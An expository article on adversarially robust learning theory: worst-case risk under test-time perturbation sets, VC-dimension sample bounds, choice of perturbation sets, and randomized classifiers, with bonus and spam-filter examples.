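# Learning when the worst perturbed version of each input counts

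## Ordinary learning and an adversary at test time

Adversarially robust learning is a branch of statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a program can learn a rule from examples. It studies classifiers that must stay correct when someone tampers with their inputs. A classifier takes an input, such as an email or an image, and returns a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". In the model most of the theory uses, an adversary looks at each input that arrives after training and replaces it with a version from a known set of allowed ones. An input counts as an error if the classifier mislabels any version in its set.

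Up to constant factors, a guarantee that holds for every data distribution needs no more examples with the adversary than without. For some years, the best general guarantees required a number of examples that could grow exponentially with the complexity of the classifiers under consideration. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, removed the exponential growth in August. When some available classifier makes no mistakes, the new guarantee matched the one for ordinary learning up to a constant factor. In other cases it had extra logarithmic factors, which Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) removed in September in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. But a learner can't always succeed with this few examples by picking the classifier that fits them best, a method that is close to ideal in ordinary learning.

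### Learning from a sample

Suppose a company wants a program to decide which employees deserve a bonus. This example comes from *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs* (Feige, Mansour and Schapire, 2015), which first stated the model in general form. The example works just as well without an adversary. For simplicity, let each employee's record contain only the number of hours worked in a week, which is the input $x$. The label $y$ is 1 if the employee deserves a bonus and 0 if not.

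Learning theory assumes that pairs $(x,y)$ come from some probability distribution $D$, which fixes how often each combination of hours and merit turns up. The learner doesn't know $D$. It has only a sample of $n$ labelled examples, each an independent draw from $D$, and from these it must produce a classifier $h$. The loss on an example is 1 if $h(x)\neq y$ and 0 otherwise. The ordinary risk of $h$ is its expected loss on a fresh example:

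$$R(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[h(x)\neq y\right].$$

Without $D$ the learner cannot compute this. It can compute the empirical risk, the share of the sample that $h$ gets wrong:

$$\hat R(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[h(x_i)\neq y_i\right].$$

A classifier with low empirical risk may still do badly on new inputs. A program could achieve zero empirical risk by memorising the sample, repeating the stored label for any number of hours it has seen before and answering "no bonus" to everything else. But if the time clock records hours so finely that no value repeats, the program will refuse a bonus to every later employee who deserves one. This is overfitting, and the usual remedy is to fix a limited set of classifiers, called the hypothesis class $H$, before looking at the data. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) then means choosing the member of $H$ with the lowest empirical risk.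 For the bonus problem, a natural $H$ is the class of thresholds, where $h_t(x)=1$ exactly when $x\geq t$.

The restriction helps for a reason that is easiest to see when $H$ is finite and one of its members is perfect. Call a classifier bad if its risk exceeds some small $\varepsilon$. A bad classifier gets one random example right with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it gets all $n$ right with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n\leq e^{-\varepsilon n}$. ERM goes wrong only if some bad classifier survives the whole sample, and the chance of that is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Once

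$$n\geq\frac{\ln(|H|/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

this chance is at most $\delta$. A guarantee of this shape, risk at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, goes by the name of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

But there are infinitely many thresholds, so the formula is useless for them as it stands. The important quantity is how many different ways the class can label a given set of points. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$ measures this as the largest number of points that $H$ can label in every possible way. For one employee who works 35 hours, thresholds can produce both labels, since a threshold at 30 gives a bonus and a threshold at 40 does not. If a second employee works 42 hours, thresholds can reward both, neither, or only the second, but no threshold rewards only the first. The same is true of any two points on a line, so thresholds have $d=1$.

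On ten distinct points, thresholds produce 11 of the 1,024 possible labellings. More generally, a class of VC dimension $d$ produces at most $(en/d)^d$ labellings of $n$ points once $n\geq d$. This bound is polynomial in $n$, while the number of possible labellings is $2^n$. With some extra work, the number of labellings the class produces can replace $|H|$ in the argument above. Linear classifiers on $p$ features have $d=p+1$. The class of all possible classifiers on an infinite set of inputs, including memorisers, has infinite $d$, and no fixed sample size is enough to learn it for every distribution.

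For thresholds, a direct calculation is even shorter. Suppose the true cutoff is 40 hours and ERM returns a threshold that is too high, with risk above $\varepsilon$. Then no example fell in the interval just above 40 that contains a share $\varepsilon$ of the employees, which happens with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The same bound holds for a threshold that is too low. So $n\geq\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples suffice, whatever the distribution of hours. For 5 per cent error with 99 per cent confidence, that is 106 employees.

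All of this assumed that some member of $H$ is perfect, which is called the realizable case. In the agnostic case the learner doesn't assume this and aims only for a risk within $\varepsilon$ of the best member of $H$. This fits the bonus example better, since no cutoff on hours will match anybody's idea of merit exactly. The best possible learners need on the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples in the realizable case and $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ in the agnostic one. The agnostic case has $\varepsilon^2$ because a single mistake no longer rules a classifier out, so the learner has to compare noisy measurements of error rates. With 400 examples, the typical chance deviation in measuring an error rate of 20 per cent is about two percentage points. ERM comes within a logarithmic factor of these sample sizes, so ordinary learning is in that sense a solved problem, at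 least if we ignore computing time.

### Changing the inputs after training

Now suppose a manager can edit the records before the program reads them, but only by rounding an employee's hours up or down to a multiple of ten. Someone who worked 38 hours may appear as 30 or 40, and someone who worked 41 may appear as 40 or 50. The perturbation set $U(x)$ is the set of versions that the adversary, here the manager, may substitute for $x$, so $U(38)=\{30,40\}$.

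First, an employee's true record $x$ comes from $D$. The manager then sees $x$ and picks a version $z$ from $U(x)$, and the program receives only $z$. Its answer is judged against the label of the original $x$. The learner's loss is computed on the worst version in $U(x)$ and is called the worst-case loss, so we can assume the manager knows the classifier in advance. The training sample contains true records with true labels, and the learner knows $U$. The learner may generate altered copies of its own examples while it trains, as adversarial training of neural networks does, but nobody else has altered the sample.

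"Realizable" is a stronger condition here, because some member of $H$ must be right on every allowed version of essentially every input. Suppose merit begins at 40 hours and the company employs people at both 38 and 41. The threshold at 40 has zero ordinary risk, but the manager can change either employee's record to 40, and any answer the program gives for 40 is wrong for one of them. If instead nobody works between 30 and 40 hours, a threshold at 35 is right about every allowed version of every record.

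Feige and colleagues give two reasons for studying the worst case when milder assumptions are available. A guarantee against the worst choice also covers rounding by accident or habit, and some corruption is hostile, as it may be when a manager wants bonuses for friends. But the guarantee is pessimistic, and may be far stricter than a company with merely sloppy records needs.

### Why this differs from poisoned training data

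An older line of theory studies an adversary who corrupts the training data instead of the test inputs. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two main models in this line. Under malicious noise at rate $\eta$, the adversary gains control of each training example independently with probability $\eta$, and may replace the examples it controls with anything. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole sample of $n$ examples before choosing about $\eta n$ of them to corrupt. Both models are closely related to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a training set. Security researchers call the test-time counterpart evasion.

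An adversary who poisons the training data can change a small fraction of the examples in any way, while an adversary at test time can change every input, but only within that input's perturbation set. With poisoned data, the noise rate $\eta$ puts a floor under the error, because the adversary can make two different true rules produce samples that look alike, and more data of the same kind don't separate them. For learners that output a deterministic rule, the floor is $\eta/(1-\eta)$ under malicious noise and $2\eta$ under nasty noise, for any class that meets mild conditions. If the attacker controls 5 per cent of the sample, these floors are about 5.3 and 10 per cent. There is no such floor at test time, where the damage depends on how the perturbation sets of differently labelled inputs overlap and can be zero even if the adversary changes every input.

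Given unlimited computing time, plain ERM still works on poisoned data. The learner searches $H$ for the classifier that agrees with the corrupted sample most often, and for any class of finite VC dimension this brings the error down to the order of $\eta$, as Blanc and colleagues note. The natural counterpart of ERM for the test-time problem, which fits every allowed version of every training example, can fail even for a class with $d=1$ and clean data. This makes the test-time problem statistically stranger than the poisoning problem, even though its adversary looks weaker.

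### Where the model comes from

Planning for the worst is a much older idea than machine learning. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a maximin rule for decisions under severe uncertainty, which selects the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Robust optimisation, which became a field in its own right in the 1970s, applies this rule to engineering and planning problems in which some quantity could take any value in a known set. By the early 2000s, a few researchers had begun to build classifiers this way.

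*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on adversarial inputs back to 2004, when two groups showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam message could get it past a linear filter while keeping it readable.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, then proposed a model close to the modern one. They were concerned with features that are present in training but missing later, such as a telltale word that spammers stop using or a camera pixel that fails. In their game, the classifier trains on intact data, and an opponent may then set up to $K$ features of each input to zero, choosing those whose removal hurts the classifier most. They tested this on artificial data with 20 features, one far more informative than the rest, and deleted that feature from the test inputs increasingly often. The error of a standard linear classifier rose, while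 the error of their classifier, trained to withstand the deletion of any one feature, stayed roughly flat. They also considered a weaker opponent who must delete the same features from every input, though this version surprisingly appeared harder to compute.

Adversarial images brought the subject wide attention. In 2013 researchers reported that a change too small to see could make a deep neural network misclassify a picture, and that the same change could make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify it too. *Evasion Attacks Against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio et al., 2013) showed how easily an attacker could evade systems that detect malware in PDF files. For images, the perturbation set usually contains every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small radius $r$.

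In Feige and colleagues' model, $U(x)$ is any finite list of versions of $x$, with no radius or other notion of distance, and the altered records may even be a different kind of object from the originals. Much of robust optimisation measures a disturbance by its size, which suits pixels but is little help in describing a manager who over- or understates somebody's part in a project. Feige and colleagues also let the adversary move after seeing the input. In a closely related model from the same year, the adversary commits beforehand to one of $m$ rules for altering inputs. Expressing Feige and colleagues' stronger adversary in that model requires a separate rule for every way of assigning a version to each input, so 100 possible inputs with two versions each would require $2^{100}$ rules.

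*Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) describes the 2015 model as extending the missing-features model from deletions to arbitrary changes and from linear classifiers to any hypothesis class. The original guarantee on sample size required $H$ to be finite. The 2018 paper required only a finite VC dimension, but it kept each input's list of perturbed versions finite. In 2019 Montasser, Hanneke and Nathan Srebro allowed $U(x)$ to be any non-empty set, so one definition covered both the pixel changes and the rounded work hours.

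## Choosing which perturbed versions to allow

If the perturbation map $U$ satisfies $U(x)=\{x\}$ for every input $x$, the adversary can't change anything and the problem is ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved their guarantee for every possible map, so it doesn't show which one to use. The choice therefore depends on a judgment about what an attacker could plausibly do, and a classifier with low worst-case risk for the chosen $U$ may still fail on perturbed versions that $U$ excludes.

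### Lists, balls and transformations

A list of at most $k$ versions suits problems where the possible changes are few and known, such as rounded work hours. Feige and colleagues also limit how many originals each altered record can come from. This second limit matters even in the rounding example, because each employee has at most two versions, but if hours are whole numbers, a record of 40 can come from any of the 19 values from 31 to 49.

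Word substitutions also form a finite but often very long list. A ten-word message with three substitutes for each word has $4^{10}$ versions, or about a million. If the adversary may change at most two words, 436 remain. Such a list leaves out inserted words, changes of order and paraphrases of whole sentences. It may also include versions that change the meaning, because a substitute that works in one sentence can fail in another. For example, "important" can replace "critical" in "a critical role" but may change the meaning of "a critical review".

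The usual sets for images, which limit the change to each pixel, are one kind of ball of radius $r$,

$$U(x)=\{z:\|z-x\|\leq r\}.$$

Researchers measure the difference between an image $x$ and a perturbed version $z$ with the maximum norm $\|z-x\|_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single number, or the Euclidean norm $\|z-x\|_2$, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, which researchers scale to lie between 0 and 1. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) uses the common radii of 8/255 for the maximum norm and 0.5 for the Euclidean norm. The first radius allows every number to change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, about 3 per cent of the range.

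Neither of these balls contains the other. Moving all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, which is well outside the Euclidean ball. Moving one number by 0.5 stays inside the Euclidean ball but is about 16 times the maximum-norm limit.

A ball is easy to describe and search, but it's a poor model of what people regard as the same picture, because tilting a camera slightly can change many pixels a lot. To include such changes, we can take $U(x)=\{T_\theta(x):\theta\in\Theta\}$, where $T_\theta$ might rotate the image by an angle $\theta$ of up to 30 degrees. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) surveys attacks that use rotations, shifts, smooth deformations, and changes of hue or lighting. Each family is narrow. For example, a set of rotations doesn't include noise or changes of lighting.

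*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) contrasts invisible noise with small stickers on traffic signs. For stickers, a natural choice of $U(x)$ is the set of all images that differ from $x$ only inside a small patch, by any amount. For changes that have no convenient formula, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes learning a model of natural variation from data and training against what it generates. The perturbation set then depends on how well that model captures the variation.

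### When a version deserves a different label

Judging every answer by the label of the original $x$ makes sense only if every version in $U(x)$ deserves that label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call this assumption "truth proximity". Suppose employees deserve a bonus if they work at least 40 hours, and one employee works 42. A ball of radius 1 runs from 41 to 43, so every version in it deserves a bonus. If the radius is 3, the ball also includes 39 hours, and a classifier that correctly refuses a bonus there is counted as wrong on the employee who works 42.

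How large $r$ can be depends on the data. Gourdeau's doctoral thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), contrasts CIFAR-10, where classes such as boats and dogs are well separated, with the handwritten digits of MNIST, where a three could easily become an eight.

The alternative is to judge each version by its own true label. Let $c$ be the true labelling rule and $B_r(x)$ the ball around $x$. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, define the two risks as

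$$R^C_r(h,c)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[\exists z\in B_r(x): h(z)\neq c(x)\right],$$

$$R^E_r(h,c)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[\exists z\in B_r(x): h(z)\neq c(z)\right].$$

They call $R^C$ the constant-in-the-ball risk, because avoiding an error at $x$ requires $h$ to give the same answer throughout the ball. They call $R^E$ the exact-in-the-ball risk, because avoiding an error requires $h$ to match $c$ throughout the ball. Diochnos and colleagues call these corrupted-instance risk and error-region risk, respectively. They also describe a prediction-change risk, which counts an error whenever $h(z)\neq h(x)$ and so needs no true labels. All three risks are equal if $h$ is right on every unperturbed input and truth proximity holds.

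Otherwise they can disagree completely. Suppose half of a company's employees work 36 hours and half work 44. Employees who work at least 38 hours have merit, and the manager can misstate anyone's hours by up to 3. A 36-hour employee's record can then show anything from 33 to 39 hours, and a 44-hour employee's record anything from 41 to 47.

| Classifier | Ordinary risk | Constant-in-the-ball risk | Exact-in-the-ball risk |
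|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus from 38 hours (the true rule) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Bonus from 40 hours | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The whole difference comes from records between 38 and 39 hours. Under the true rule, these records earn a bonus, which is wrong if the employee actually worked 36 hours but right if they worked 38. With the threshold at 40, they earn no bonus, which is right for the employee who worked 36 hours but wrong for anyone who worked 38.

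When a dishonest manager alters a time record, the original label is surely the right standard, since the employee still worked 36 hours. The perturbed version's own label fits better when the adversary changes the thing being classified rather than a record of it. For example, if a spammer edits a message until it no longer advertises anything, a filter that lets it through has made no mistake.

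Judging by the original label can also give a useless classifier a lower risk than the true rule. Suppose the inputs are strings of random bits, the adversary can flip one bit, and the true label is 1 exactly when three particular bits are all 1. The true rule has constant-in-the-ball risk 1/2, because a flip can change its answer if all three bits are 1 (probability 1/8) or if exactly one is 0 (probability 3/8). A classifier that always answers 0 has risk 1/8. Gourdeau's thesis proves that always answering 0 has lower risk than the true rule for every rule of this type, whatever the number of bits.

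Comparing predictions with the original input's label can also make a bad classifier look safe. Suppose the true rule requires 5 bits to be 1, while the learned rule requires those 5 and 45 others. From any input, an adversary can make the two rules disagree with at most six flips, by setting the 5 shared bits to 1 and one of the others to 0. But if all 50 bits start at 0, the adversary needs 50 flips to make the learned rule's output differ from the original label. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition partly because of gaps like this.

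Under the exact-in-the-ball risk, the learner needs true labels at points where it has no data. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example with two candidate rules, one that labels each input by its first bit and one that labels it by its second. The two bits are always equal in the data, so no sample can distinguish the rules. Flipping either bit makes them differ, and any answer is then wrong under one of the rules, so every classifier has risk at least 1/2 under one of them. They extended this argument to show that, when the data distribution is arbitrary, a learner can efficiently handle only trivial classes of rules on bit strings, even against a single flip. This result does not apply to the general guarantees of 2019 and 2026, which define errors by the original label, and the sample supplies that label.

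### Enlarging the set

Suppose $U(x)\subseteq V(x)$ for every $x$. A maximum over a larger set can't be smaller, so for any classifier $h$

$$\max_{z\in U(x)}\mathbb{1}[h(z)\neq y]\leq\max_{z\in V(x)}\mathbb{1}[h(z)\neq y].$$

Averaging over $D$ preserves the inequality, so the worst-case risk of $h$ under $V$ is at least its risk under $U$. Since this holds for every $h$, the lowest worst-case risk within $H$ is also at least as high under $V$ as under $U$. The same argument works for the exact-in-the-ball risk.

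But this compares the same classifier, or the same class, under two sets, so it doesn't mean that training against a larger set gives a worse result on the smaller one. In experiments, *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found that training at a larger radius generally gave better protection against small changes as well, though it made the detectors somewhat worse at detecting unaltered malware.

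A designer who expects several kinds of attack can take the union of their sets, $U(x)=U_1(x)\cup\dots\cup U_m(x)$. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) did this with balls under different norms. Accuracy on a union cannot exceed the lowest accuracy on any of its parts, as *S2O* (2026) notes when testing against three norms at once. It can be much lower, because different attacks may succeed on different inputs. If a classifier withstands one kind of attack on 60 per cent of inputs and another on 50 per cent, its accuracy on the union could be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent.

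A union allows the adversary to choose one kind of change, but not to combine several. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested image classifiers on adversarial patches, which resemble stickers, with and without added noise. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a common network, fell from 60.85 per cent with patches alone to 12.49 per cent when the images also had scattered extreme pixels. To cover such combinations, $U(x)$ has to include noisy versions of the patched images, which makes it far larger than the union of patches and noise.

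### Checking a proposed set

One way to check whether $U$ is too large is to show people its most extreme versions, without the originals, and see whether they still give the original labels. The classifier's accuracy can't reveal this. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), the researchers distorted pictures until the objects were lost in coloured noise, yet the network kept its original answer with nearly full confidence. On CIFAR-10, the distortions reached a Euclidean size of about 16, roughly 32 times the usual radius. If $U$ contained these images, the network's answers on them would be counted as correct.

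It's also worth searching the training sample for inputs with opposite labels whose sets overlap. Balls of radius $r$ overlap when the inputs are at most $2r$ apart, because both then contain the midpoint. Such an overlap can create an error that no classifier avoids, as with the employees at 38 and 41 hours. Finding no overlap is only partly reassuring, because a set can still cross the true cutoff, as one does in the example with employees at 36 and 44 hours.

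To see whether $U$ is too small, a designer can collect changes that occur in real use and test the classifier on those that fall outside the set. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports a similar test with synthetic changes. The researchers adapted 40 pretrained networks to withstand maximum-norm changes of 4/255, then tested them under two other norms and on 11 common kinds of damage, including blur, snow and compression. Convolutional networks, an older design that uses small local filters to process an image, often did best, so the result of such a test depends on the network as well as on $U$. The researchers also acknowledge that synthetic damage still differs from what occurs in the real world.

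### Robustness to changes outside the set

Recent experiments give little reason to expect that training a classifier against one kind of change will protect it from another. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) found that networks degrade substantially even when only the radius differs from the one used in training. In the malware experiments, training against structural edits to programs gave no protection against small changes spread across the whole input, and training against those small changes did not reliably help with structural edits.

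Dai and colleagues studied what happens when defenders learn of new attacks one at a time. Fine-tuning a network on a new kind of attack can weaken its resistance to the old one. They bounded the gap between a network's expected losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ under two perturbation sets. If $s(x)$ is the vector of scores from which the network picks a label, then with high probability

$$L_1-L_2\leq\frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\max_{z\in U_1(x_i)}\|s(z)-s(x_i)\|_2+\max_{z\in U_2(x_i)}\|s(z)-s(x_i)\|_2\right)+D_n,$$

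where $M$ limits how fast the loss changes with the scores and $D_n$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. If neither kind of change moves the scores far from their unperturbed values, the two losses must be close. A penalty on these movements during training gave them a 5.48 per cent gain in accuracy on a union of Euclidean changes, deformations and colour changes. But the bound contains the movement under both sets, so it promises nothing about a kind of attack that nobody has yet measured.

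Training on every kind of perturbation at once doesn't remove the conflict. Xie and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 against seven attacks together, two based on norms and five on colour. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, under a maximum-norm attack and one of the colour attacks. RAMP and MNG are earlier training methods, and TaFD is their own method.

| Method | ResNet-34, maximum norm | ResNet-34, colour | MobileViT-XS, maximum norm | MobileViT-XS, colour |
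|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5 | 2.9 | 21.3 | 3.2 |
| MNG | 4.7 | 30.3 | 19.1 | 13.9 |
| TaFD | 13.6 | 37.4 | 22.4 | 21.6 |

Their explanation concerns the gradient $g$, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in the input. A small Euclidean change of size $r$ can raise the loss by about $r\|g\|_2$, so robustness to such changes requires a short gradient. To be robust to colour changes, the network needs a gradient perpendicular to every direction in which they move the image. But to classify, it must also keep some sensitivity along a useful direction $u$. If $u$ lies at 30 degrees to the colour directions, its component perpendicular to them is only half as long as $u$. The shortest gradient that keeps the same sensitivity along $u$ is then twice as long as it would be without the colour requirement, so complete insensitivity to colour doubles the network's sensitivity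 to small Euclidean changes.

This analysis covers only small changes. The table suggests that the severity of the conflict also depends on the network, since MNG was lopsided on ResNet-34 but fairly balanced on MobileViT-XS. TaFD reduces the conflict by predicting which group of attacks an input belongs to and sending it through a part of the network trained for that group. It learns those groups from attacks supplied during training, so the designer still has to choose which attacks to include.

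## Writing down the worst-case risk and comparing it with ordinary risk

Once a designer has chosen the perturbation sets, the worst-case risk takes one line to write. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, define it as

$$R_U(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{z\in U(x)}\mathbb{1}[h(z)\neq y]\right].$$

The maximum is over all allowed versions $z$ of $x$, with the label $y$ fixed, so it is 1 if $h$ mislabels any of them. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is over fresh examples from $D$, so $R_U(h)$ is the probability that such an example has at least one allowed version that $h$ mislabels. When $U(x)$ is a ball, this is the constant-in-the-ball risk.

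The corresponding average over the learner's sample is

$$\hat R_U(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{z\in U(x_i)}\mathbb{1}[h(z)\neq y_i].$$

If $U(x)$ contains $x$ along with other versions, the difference between $R_U(h)$ and the ordinary risk $R(h)$ is the share of examples that $h$ gets right as they stand but wrong in some altered form. (The manager who has to round every record is an exception, since $U(38)=\{30,40\}$ leaves out 38 itself.)

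When $U(x)$ is a ball of radius $r$, the adversary can make $h$ answer "spam" on any input within $r$ of the region that $h$ labels as spam. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, point out that this enlarged region may have no well-defined probability under the usual (Borel) rules, even if the original region has one. They attribute some incorrect proofs in the literature to neglect of such details. The problem doesn't arise with finite lists, and in Euclidean space Lebesgue's broader notion of a measurable set removes it.

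### Four messages, four ways of choosing a version

Suppose a mail filter receives four messages, all equally likely. Two more texts, $s$ and $t$, appear only when someone edits one of the four. The last two columns of the table give two editing rules that an adversary might apply to all incoming mail.

| Message | True label | Allowed versions | Rule 1 gives | Rule 2 gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
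| $x_1$ | spam | $x_1, s$ | $x_1$ | $s$ |
| $x_2$ | spam | $x_2, t$ | $t$ | $x_2$ |
| $x_3$ | legitimate | $x_3, s, t$ | $s$ | $t$ |
| $x_4$ | legitimate | $x_4$ | $x_4$ | $x_4$ |

Classifiers A and B are both right about the four original messages. A calls $s$ and $t$ legitimate, while B calls them spam. Their risks depend on how the version is chosen:

| Choice of version | Risk of A | Risk of B |
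|---|---|---|
| The original message | 0 | 0 |
| A random allowed version, all equally likely | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| The worse of the two rules, applied to every message | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The worst version of each message | 1/2 | 1/4 |

With random versions, A is wrong half the time on $x_1$ and half the time on $x_2$, which averages to 1/4 over the four messages. B is wrong only on $x_3$, two times in three, which averages to 1/6. If the adversary picks versions by rule 1, A lets $x_2$ through, and under rule 2 it lets $x_1$ through. B blocks $x_3$ under both rules. So each classifier makes one mistake in four under either rule.

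An adversary who reads each message before editing it can turn $x_1$ into $s$ and $x_2$ into $t$, and A then misses both. Neither rule makes both edits. B still errs only on $x_3$, so its risk stays at 1/4, the lowest worst-case risk any classifier can reach here. A company that tested its filters only against the two rules would see no difference between A and B, although an adaptive spammer can make A's risk twice B's.

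### Committing to a rule before seeing the input

The comparison between the last two rows holds in general. Let $T_1,\dots,T_m$ be any rules that turn each $x$ into a member of $U(x)$. On any given example, the loss under rule $T_j$ can't exceed the loss on the worst version. Averaging over $D$ preserves this, and since it holds for every $j$, it also holds for the most harmful rule:

$$\max_{j}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}[h(T_j(x))\neq y]\right]\;\leq\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{z\in U(x)}\mathbb{1}[h(z)\neq y]\right].$$

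On the left, the maximum is outside the expectation, so the adversary makes one choice for all inputs, while on the right it is inside, so the adversary chooses separately for each input. The two sides are equal if some rule on the list does the most damage possible on nearly every input, as both rules do to B.

The size of the gap depends on which rules are on the list. A third rule that turned $x_1$ into $s$ and $x_2$ into $t$ would raise A's fixed-rule risk to 1/2. This example has only $2\times2\times3\times1=12$ possible rules, and if all 12 were on the list, the order of maximum and expectation would not matter for any classifier. Feige and colleagues use the same step in their analysis, collecting the adversary's choices for all inputs into one long vector, which lets them move the maximum outside the expectation.

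Mansour, Aviad Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz studied the adversary who commits to a fixed rule in advance in *Robust Probabilistic Inference* (2015), with spam and equipment failure as their motivating examples. A fixed rule seems to me the more natural model for many failures, because a broken sensor damages every reading in the same way, whereas a spammer usually looks at the message before altering it. Mansour's *Robust inference and local algorithms* treats both versions and reports efficient, near-optimal policies for each. So the reason to prefer a fixed rule, where it is realistic, is that the classifier's measured risk then excludes damage that nobody can do. Feige and colleagues acknowledge that their stronger adversary may raise the error rate.

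More data can't close this gap, because it is a difference between the two risks, not an error in estimating them. More data can help when the adversary corrupts the sample itself. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that if an algorithm withstands an adversary who can't see the sample, a simple modification of it withstands the corresponding adversary who can. The modified algorithm takes a polynomially larger sample and runs the original on a random subset of it.

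### Classifiers that choose at random

A filter may also pick its classifier at random. Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over classifiers, from which the filter draws a new $h$ for each message. If the adversary knows $\mu$ but has to choose the version before the draw, the worst-case risk is

$$R_U^{\text{before}}(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{z\in U(x)}\Pr_{h\sim\mu}[h(z)\neq y]\right].$$

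If the adversary sees which $h$ came up and then chooses, it is

$$R_U^{\text{after}}(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}\left[R_U(h)\right].$$

By the same argument as for fixed rules, the risk when the adversary moves before the draw is never higher than the risk when the adversary moves after it. Randomising doesn't help against an adversary who moves after the draw, because the average of the classifiers' worst-case risks can't be lower than the smallest of them. A spammer can become such an adversary if a filter draws one classifier each morning and keeps it all day, which gives the spammer time to find out which one it is.

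Two more classifiers for the four messages show how mixing can help. C calls $s$ spam and $t$ legitimate, and D does the reverse. Both classify the original messages correctly, and each has worst-case risk 1/2, since C fails on $x_2$ and $x_3$ and D fails on $x_1$ and $x_3$. Suppose the filter tosses a fair coin to choose between them for each message. An adversary who moves before the toss succeeds half the time on each of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, so the risk is 3/8. The gain comes entirely from $x_3$, where the adversary has to guess whether $s$ or $t$ will be blocked. If the adversary moves after the toss, it knows which one will be blocked, and the risk is 1/2 again.

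Feige et al. and Attias et al. both use the risk before the draw for mixtures that an algorithm builds from members of $H$. Under this risk, a mixture's loss on a perturbed version of an input is the probability that it errs on that version.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give an example in which mixing two classifiers lowers the worst-case risk. Half the data sit at 0 with label $-1$, a quarter at $-1$ with label $+1$, and a quarter at 1 with label $+1$. The adversary can move any point by up to 1. One classifier predicts $+1$ only to the left of $-1/2$, the other only to the right of $1/2$. The adversary can make either classifier wrong on every point, so each has risk 1. But moving a point from 0 in either direction causes an error in only one of the two classifiers, so an even mixture has risk 3/4.

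I wouldn't read too much into either example, because a deterministic classifier beats the mixture in both. In Meunier and colleagues' problem, it is the classifier that always answers $-1$, with worst-case risk 1/2, and in the four-message problem it is B. Mixing helps when the available classifiers fail on different versions and none is good enough alone. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture does better, but its adversary also incurs a penalty for attacking. The result doesn't carry over to the plain worst-case risk, since no mixture can beat B.

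The adversary may randomise too. This gives no advantage against a known $\mu$, because the adversary always has a best reply that sends each input to a single version. Randomising can help if the adversary commits first. In Meunier and colleagues' example, if the adversary always moves 0 to the right, the defender can switch to the classifier that withstands this move, at a risk of 1/2. An adversary who moves 0 left or right with equal probability keeps the risk at 3/4. Meunier and colleagues proved that, for bounded losses satisfying a mild continuity condition, the value is the same whichever side commits first, provided both can randomise.

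Random answers are awkward for decisions such as bonuses, where two identical records should get the same result. One remedy is to replace the mixture with its majority vote. The vote can be wrong on a version $z$ only if at least half of the mixture, by weight, is wrong there, so

$$\mathbb{1}[\text{vote}(z)\neq y]\leq 2\Pr_{h\sim\mu}[h(z)\neq y].$$

Taking the maximum over $U(x)$ and then the average over $D$ shows that the vote's worst-case risk is at most twice $R_U^{\text{before}}(\mu)$. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) uses a similar approach for classifiers that use random numbers internally. It fixes several sets of random numbers in advance and combines the resulting classifiers by vote. The number of sets needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of the adversary's options.

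### Moving or reweighting the whole distribution

We can also describe an attack by how it changes the distribution $D$. If the adversary edits every input, the altered inputs and original labels follow a new distribution $Q$, and the adversary seeks the $Q$ with the highest ordinary risk. Whether this is the same problem as before depends on which $Q$ are allowed.

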